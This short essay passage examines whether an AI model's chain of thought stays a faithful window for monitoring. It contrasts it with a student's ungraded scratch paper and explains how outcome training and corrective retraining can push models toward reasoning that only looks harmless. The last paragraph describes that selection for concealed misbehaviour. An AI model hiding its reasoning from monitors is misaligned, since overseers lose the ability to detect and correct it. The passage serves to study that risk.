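Suppose a physics student tries three equations on scratch paper, crosses out two and hands in a clean solution. If the teacher marks only the clean copy, the student has no reason to hide a guess or a false start on the scratch paper. A model whose chain of thought isn't graded is in a similar position. A grader can check whether the submitted solution is valid, and anyone who wants to know where the answer came from can read the scratch work. In Young's experiment, for example, models mentioned the planted hint far more often in their chains of thought than in their final responses.

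The comparison with physics education fails in several ways. Under GRPO, rewarding the submitted solution also reinforces every token of the chain of thought before it. The same network writes both, so training it to produce polished solutions can change the chain of thought even if nobody grades it. Korbak and colleagues warn of this indirect pressure.

Students seldom write scratch work they don't use, but models may, because outcome rewards don't reliably remove useless text, as *Vestigial reasoning in RL* points out. On a long problem, however, a model's scratch work can reveal more than a student's, because the model may have to write down intermediate results that a student could remember.

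A teacher can throw a student's scratch paper away, but developers want to read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. If they change the training whenever they find such signs, they may end up selecting for models whose chain of thought looks harmless.
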